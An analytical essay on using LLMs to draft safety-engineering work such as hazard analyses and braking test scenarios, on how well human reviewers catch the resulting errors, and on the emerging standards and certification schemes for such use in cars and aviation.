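A more structured workflow can improve an LLM's list of hazards. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes one in which the LLM first expands a short account of a system into a fuller description and requirements. Engineers review these before the LLM proposes any hazards, and a search tool supplies the LLM with safety knowledge. On a limited example from collaborative manufacturing, the workflow gave better and more clearly structured results than simply prompting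 an LLM, and took less expert effort than traditional workshops. It was still less complete than the experts' own analysis, so a company that replaced its workshops with this workflow would save time but miss some hazards. Adding the LLM's suggestions to a workshop instead might avoid that loss.

Rating the listed hazards is a separate source of error. *SAFARI* contains 3,000 hazard analyses from car projects, and two engineers who reviewed each one agreed on about 90% of the entries. The LLMs usually identified the people at risk but were poor at explaining how the driving situation led to the danger. They also rated 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had placed at ASIL A to C as "quality management", which brings no safety requirements under ISO 26262. The share rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A reviewer with a long table is likely to concentrate on the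 entries with a high ASIL and pass over the low ratings, where these errors appear, so it would be wiser to start with the low ratings.

Siddique uses a simple model to argue that the order of work matters. Suppose engineers alone would find 85% of the hazards and an LLM alone 65%. If the engineers start from the LLM's list, Siddique assumes that the list narrows their thinking to 80% of its usual range and leaves only 30% of their effort for independent search. They keep 70% of the findings that the list lacks, and managers cut their time to 60%. Multiplied together, these factors reduce the engineers' own detection rate from 85% to about 8.6%, and the team finds

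0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineers would have found alone. If the engineers finish their own analysis before consulting the LLM, the model gives 90%.

Siddique presents the figures as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison also favours engineers who start alone, because the calculation doesn't cut their time. If their time were also cut by 40%, their result would drop from 90% to about 67% and the advantage would disappear. The advantage would also nearly disappear if the LLM found 90% of the hazards by itself, because the calculation would then give about 91% when the LLM starts and 92% when the engineers do. The case for letting engineers go first is therefore good where they have enough time and the LLM misses hazards that they would find.

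Some failures leave no trace in the list of hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis to an LLM-based hazard analysis tool. It identifies dangers including a model call that the software never logs and a report that goes out while validation errors are still open. Even an excellent reader of the finished report would probably miss both, so the software has to prevent them.

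### Making review stronger

A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting some in the drafts they check. If it plants 100 errors and reviewers miss 20, the true share missed for errors of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before release. Planting errors on a large scale is feasible. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a system that inserted bugs into AI-written code for a course with 917 students.

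Those bugs were mostly small local changes, such as a different operator or number, which are easier to see than a missing requirement. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted defects can overstate detection. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of wrong numbers but 50% of omissions, and the carmaker has 100 serious errors, 50 of each kind. Reviewers would miss about 30, but a test that planted only wrong numbers would predict ten. The company should therefore plant omissions too, preferably ones that LLMs have made in its earlier projects.

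Planted errors may also help reviewers improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain the rise.

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. A reviewer of LLM-drafted test scenarios could first write down the conditions that the regulation requires, then open the draft. This works well against omissions but uses up some of the time the LLM saved, so a company might require it only for a random sample and for high-impact work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) offers a model for sampling. An engineer redid 322 of the LLM's decisions about which publications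 might be relevant to a review, without seeing what it had decided. The two agreed on 91.4%, and the LLM had wrongly excluded 2 of the 53 publications that the engineer included.

Smaller batches are a reasonable response to overload, but the evidence for them is indirect. He and colleagues observed what happened as the load grew but didn't test whether the same reviewers would catch more errors at ten items a day than at fifty. Limiting batch size also helps only if the remaining items wait for review instead of going through unread. Some work may not need review at all. By the test-count formula, a long enough run of correct items could justify ending the review of meeting notes.

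Reviewers can also check the evidence instead of rereading the text, for example by recalculating a braking threshold or opening the clause a requirement cites. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example, although its reviewers were LLMs. All 20 reviews that looked up a line showing that a figure was wrong corrected the figure, and all 16 errors the reviewers missed came from reviews that never looked at such a line.

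For people, the benefit is less certain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the usual record of the agent's steps, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves the question of which evidence improves reviews of AI-written code to future work. The best candidates are probably checks with a definite result, such as a calculation, because a reviewer can't complete them by finding the text plausible.

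### Engineers make mistakes too

A reviewer who misses errors in LLM drafts may also miss them in a colleague's, so the fair comparison is with current practice, in which one engineer writes the item and another reviews it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that engineers put a serious error in one item out of 100 and their colleagues miss 20% of these errors. Out of 20,000 items, 40 errors escape. If an LLM makes half as many errors, reviewers can miss up to 40% of them without letting more errors through than they do now.

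Few studies provide the figures for this comparison. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote or changed code and found errors in 15, all corrected before the code was saved to the project's history. According to the paper, there is no known comparable figure for people, whose early mistakes usually disappear without a record. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that checked human-written code, so their 39% can't show that people review LLMs' work worse than each other's.

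LLMs may make different kinds of errors than people do, as well as a different number. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples and found that people's code was more complex and harder to maintain, while code from the older LLMs it tested had more high-risk security flaws. Reviewers who have learned to look for their colleagues' typical mistakes may need to look for different ones in an LLM's work.

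### A trial during ordinary work

Graydon and Lehman's doubts about engineers as supervisors of LLMs call for a test with working engineers. Several carmakers could run one on tasks they already do, such as writing braking scenarios. They would assign each task at random to one of three arrangements, with equal working time:

- an engineer drafts the items and a colleague reviews them
- an LLM drafts the items and an engineer reviews them in the usual way
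- an LLM drafts the items, and the reviewer lists the required conditions before seeing them.

A panel of experts would examine a few thousand unreviewed drafts from each arrangement to estimate the error rate. The organisers would then plant errors, including omissions, in other drafts and measure the proportion that reviewers miss. Multiplying the error rate by this miss rate gives the expected number of errors per item that escape review. To check whether the planted errors are realistic, the organisers would also record which of the natural errors the panel found were caught by the reviewers. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) similarly recommends using software with known natural faults to study engineers' reliance on AI.

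The planted errors would have to be rare, or reviewers would become unusually alert. A study would need about 80 planted errors per arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from an 80% one. At one planted error per 200 items, that means about 16,000 items per arrangement, and more if the same reviewers keep missing the same kinds of error. Reviewing that many items would be far too expensive in a laboratory study, but several companies together could collect them in a year or two of normal work.

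If reviewers missed no more errors in the LLM's drafts than in the engineers', companies would have good reason to treat human review as a control. If reviewers missed more errors in the LLM's drafts under the usual review, but not when they made their own list first, a rating scheme should lower the risk class only when reviewers make that list first.

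## Who writes the standard, and who checks that it is met?

If a trial showed that reviewers catch more errors when they list the required conditions first, a carmaker could add that step to its procedures within weeks. Getting its suppliers and competitors to do the same would take a standard and conformity assessment, the process of establishing that a product or organisation meets the standard.

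### From a company rule to a standard

Suppose the carmaker's present rule is that a competent engineer must review all LLM-drafted test scenarios. Unlike the carmaker's own engineers, a supplier's engineers can't ask the safety manager what this means. A committee that wanted to turn the rule into a standard would first have to define its terms, including whether skimming counts as review and whether a scenario is still LLM-drafted after an engineer has rewritten most of it.

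The committee would then need a requirement that a company can clearly fail, such as a rule that its reviewers must miss fewer than 10% of planted errors. An assessor could hardly prove that a company had broken a rule to "review carefully". The standard also has to specify what evidence is acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a company meets the 10% limit, for example, its reviewers can miss no more than four of 100 planted errors. Rules for change would determine whether the company has to repeat this test when it adopts a new model.

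Somebody must also check the results, and that person has to know enough about braking to judge whether the planted errors are realistic. Finally, there has to be a way to settle disputes. If the company argues that a planted error was too obscure to count, neither the company nor an assessor it pays should make the final decision.

By December 2026, no published standard appeared to include all these elements for LLMs that draft engineering artefacts, though several documents covered some of them.

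### The documents that come nearest

The most relevant published document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its scope includes AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions, as well as AI inside those functions. According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

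TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, while B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. B1 applies if the function they are developing can make automated decisions, and B2 applies if it can't. An LLM that writes the braking code is at B1 because the finished function brakes by itself. The level is less clear for an LLM that drafts test scenarios, and a standard would have to settle it. The function being tested is automatic, which suggests B1, but the scenarios have no part in its decisions, which suggests B2.

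Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that TR 5469, as a technical report, contains guidance but no mandatory requirements, so there is nothing in it that a company can fail to meet. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) comments on the report and says it is an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems.

The requirements are supposed to come in a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The German standards body DIN's page on Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, includes in the scope AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. This would cover both the LLM that writes the braking code and the one that drafts its tests. BSI, the British standards body, says experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

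AI tools may still get less attention than AI components. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026) announces a webinar by a voting member of the working group, and all its examples are of AI in finished systems, such as object recognition and robots' decisions. However, the draft that ELISA describes has an appendix on AI tools. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples. Its comment period closed in April 2026, and the series is still in development.

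Aviation has a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is needed partly because established measures of testing don't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

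The first issue of the standard will have a narrow scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits it to models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before use. It also excludes software at levels A and B. An LLM in the cockpit appears to be out of scope, because developers train LLMs mainly on unlabelled text and then refine them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An LLM that engineers use on the ground also appears to be out of scope, because the standard concerns machine learning in the finished system. One ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from June to 31 December 2026. According to EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report with supporting information should follow by mid-2027.

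The European aviation regulator, EASA, has broader plans. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers data-driven AI, which on a plain reading includes an LLM in an aircraft system. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026, to apply the framework to individual aviation domains. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work included only the first proposal. The second could matter more for engineering tools, because EASA wants each domain's rules to determine which tools need qualification.

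EASA also issues a Concept Paper, which gives companies technical guidance before binding rules exist. EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and operations with no person present. The announcement doesn't mention LLMs, and in September EASA still counted them among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss.

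ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in series-production vehicles. If a carmaker used an LLM to read camera images on the road, this would be the document to follow. Its clauses include requirements for conformity, the evaluation of assurance arguments and the re-approval of retrained models. But it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it offers little help to a team that uses an LLM to draft braking requirements.

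A full standard is at an early stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. *Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for all kinds of AI. Later parts can then deal with particular methods.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | LLM as engineering tool | LLM as component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, guidance only | In scope | In scope |
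| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | In scope | In scope |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due at the end of the month | Out of scope | Apparently out of scope in the first issue |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Left to the rules for each domain | Probably in scope, as data-driven AI |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposal, consultation closed | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
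| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, full standard begun | No specific guidelines | In scope for production road vehicles |

### What a certificate proves

Companies can already buy certificates for AI, but these certify very different things. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessment schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. The scheme for high-risk biometric systems follows a procedure in the AI Act, but it is a pilot because BSI doesn't yet have the designation it needs to issue the formal certificate.

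The other two schemes are closer to the carmaker's needs. In one, BSI tests a finished LLM application, including the company's own prompts, documents and safeguards, for qualities such as answer correctness and factual consistency. This is much better than testing the underlying model alone. In the other, BSI examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product, using a framework from the American standards agency NIST and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894. BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation.

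Suppose the carmaker sought all three kinds of certificate for its LLM that drafts braking scenarios.

| What the assessor certifies | What it would establish | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | The company has people, rules and records for governing its use of AI | That this LLM drafts correct scenarios |
| Risk management of one product | The company has identified dangers such as omitted conditions and has controls for them | How often omissions get past those controls |
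| Measured performance | The application reached a stated score on the assessor's tests | That it will do as well on another regulation or after an update, and that the score is good enough for brakes |

All three certificates could be in place even if the LLM wrote no scenario for a loaded car. The management system may name a reviewer, and the risk file may list omissions as a danger. The LLM may still score 97% in a test that examines only the scenarios it wrote, because the missing one would not lower its score.

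The performance certificate comes closest to answering the question engineers care about, but it is the hardest to do well. TÜV SÜD says that only a limited number of procedures make AI test results usable for conformity assessment. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with QuantPi, a company whose platform reports an AI system's behaviour with statistical confidence limits. The platform doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data, so an assessor could use it on a commercial LLM. The confidence limits would hold only for tasks like those in the test, so the assessor would still need to know the operational profile.

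German testing organisations will also offer three joint certificates from 2027, each with a different scope, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. One covers basic quality and safety for systems outside the high-risk category. For another, assessors review documents and visit the site to check how a provider limits the risks of a specific use. The pilot partners included the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care project, whose uses of AI differ greatly from braking software.

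ISO/IEC's draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), which would set common rules for designing such schemes, was open for comment until 3 November. Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask who the assessor is, what they examine, against which requirements, and what the certificate will count for. The last question may be decisive for the carmaker, because an assessor under ISO 26262 has no obligation to accept a general AI certificate as evidence that a tool is fit for safety work.

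### Who checks the assessors?

An assessor can be incompetent or too eager to please, so a separate accreditation body usually checks that it is fit to issue certificates. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited BSI to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. A standard for organisations that audit AI management systems has also existed since July 2025, and BSI says it will help people tell credible governance from unchecked claims. Checks on assessors are therefore well developed for management system certification, but these certificates provide the least information about an LLM's output.

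Britain already has a large AI assurance industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party assessors make up only a small part of this industry, which also includes consultancies and other firms. The roadmap identifies a lack of skills and poor access to information as obstacles for these assessors.

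Both obstacles would affect an assessment of the braking project. The assessor would need to know Regulation 152, enough statistics to judge a sample, and enough about LLMs to ask whether the order of the documents in a prompt affects the result. Few people know all three subjects, so a team would probably have to do the assessment. The carmaker could give that team its prompts, raw outputs and review records, but not the LLM supplier's training data or a full list of changes to a hosted model, which it doesn't have.

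Regulators have the same difficulty. EASA advises aviation authorities to work out early what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts they can review themselves. A standard could help by listing what a supplier must disclose. Advance notice of model changes may be enough for a tool whose output engineers check independently, but an assessor judging an LLM inside an aircraft would need much more.

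Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the British government set up a group in June 2026 to work on such problems with BCS, the professional body for computing. Financial independence may be harder to secure than skills. A company that wants a voluntary certificate usually chooses and pays its assessor, who therefore isn't financially independent in NASA's sense. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation reduces this risk, and so would requirements precise enough for another assessor to repeat the check.

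Surveys suggest that people want independent assessment. BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. In a survey by the TÜV organisations, 55% of respondents trusted independent testers most to check AI safety, while 6% trusted the manufacturers most. Both results come from organisations that sell assessments, and neither is evidence that assessed systems make fewer mistakes.

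### What the law requires

Few legal duties apply directly to an LLM that drafts braking requirements. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric identification but not this kind of engineering work. The EU has also postponed the duties for those uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update.

The standards that support the EU AI Act are at different stages. A quality management standard came out in July 2026, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says that this standard gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns good governance in general. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft, with comments due by 11 November. If the Act's original deadline had stood, companies would have had to comply before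 the DIN standard was finished.

American states have focused on the companies that build the most capable models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors may see information that no carmaker could obtain. But the law mainly addresses severe risks from frontier models, so a developer could pass every audit while its model continued to confuse loaded and empty cars.

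In dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), Franziska Weindauer, who heads the TÜV organisations' AI laboratory, calls for a compulsory independent test of every new chatbot before release. Her organisation would be well placed to sell these tests. Such a test could catch general dangers early, but it couldn't replace an assessment of the carmaker's own use, because the testers wouldn't know its prompts, its documents or how carefully its engineers review the output.

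### Too early or too late?

People who want standards soon can point to what companies do without them. TÜV-Verband's *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* reports a survey of more than 500 German companies. About 45% assessed and classified the risks of their AI uses, and the same share had a formal approval process. About 29% had taken none of the organisational measures surveyed. Among companies that use AI, 67% relied on quality assurance and human review for critical results, but only 40% logged or monitored use.

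Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, works on TS 22440. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) complains about people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He would rather ask them about requirements, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. Engineers can apply these old disciplines to LLMs without waiting for better science.

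He also finds it odd to standardise AI safety while people still debate what AI is. This is close to the main argument for waiting, which is that a committee can only base a standard on what it knows at the time. In 2024, a committee might well have accepted human review as a sufficient safeguard for LLM-written code. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment has since shown how unreliable that safeguard can be, so certification to such a standard would have given a company a false sense of security.

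Mistakes like this are hard to remove once a draft is nearly finished. Jones explains in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* that any change beyond editing at that stage sends the document back to the beginning, so he expected the committee to make only editorial changes. He was guessing about one document, but any committee that has spent years on a text has the same incentive to avoid larger changes.

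Committees working on related standards can also produce conflicting rules. When ISO's automotive committee voted on starting its own AI project, Britain asked for a year's delay so that the group behind TR 5469 could publish first. The request failed, according to Andrew in *Current Affairs in Standardisation*. Starting early gave carmakers a document sooner, but it increased the risk that the automotive rules would diverge from the general ones.

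Aviation regulators are trying both approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first". The FAA has worked with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They chose a level D function so that mistakes would do little harm.

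Working case by case shows regulators what evidence companies can produce, which a committee might have to guess. But it is slow, and success at level D is weak evidence that the same method would be adequate for brakes. EASA's approach gives every company the same guidance from the start, but some of its objectives may prove impractical. In the meantime, EASA also accepts individual applications under special conditions, so the two regulators differ less than the labels suggest.

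For LLMs used as engineering tools, a committee could reasonably standardise definitions, provenance records and rules for model changes now, because these don't depend on how good the latest model is. It could leave open the limits on error rates and the acceptance of human review as evidence, since researchers are still collecting the facts needed to settle them. ISO's plan for cars, with general requirements first and particular methods later, would allow this. The committee could also make any provisional limits expire unless someone renews them with new evidence.

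### How to tell when a standard is ready

The simplest test is whether different assessors reach the same verdict. A committee could prepare 40 project files and hide a breach in half of them, such as a provenance record with the wrong model version or a review test with no planted omissions. Two accredited assessors would judge each file separately. If they agreed on 36, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 77% and 96%. Agreement on only 25 would be little better than chance, and the committee would have to clarify the definitions. The committee would also count the hidden breaches each assessor found, since two assessors can agree because both missed the same one.

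The committee would also need evidence that meeting the standard reduces the number of errors that escape. Assessors could agree perfectly on whether a company holds a monthly meeting about AI, even if the meeting had no effect on its cars. Companies that pass may already have better engineers, so a trial would pick at random which teams adopt the standard first. Experts who didn't know which teams these were would then look for serious errors in the finished work. If the standard halved the rate from four errors in 1,000 items to two, they would have to examine about 11,700 items from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if errors cluster in certain teams.

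Finally, the organisers should repeat the assessments after the teams switch to a new model. The teams would have to produce new test results, but the requirements should still apply unchanged. If the committee has to rewrite the requirements for each new model, companies will always be working to a standard for LLMs they no longer use.
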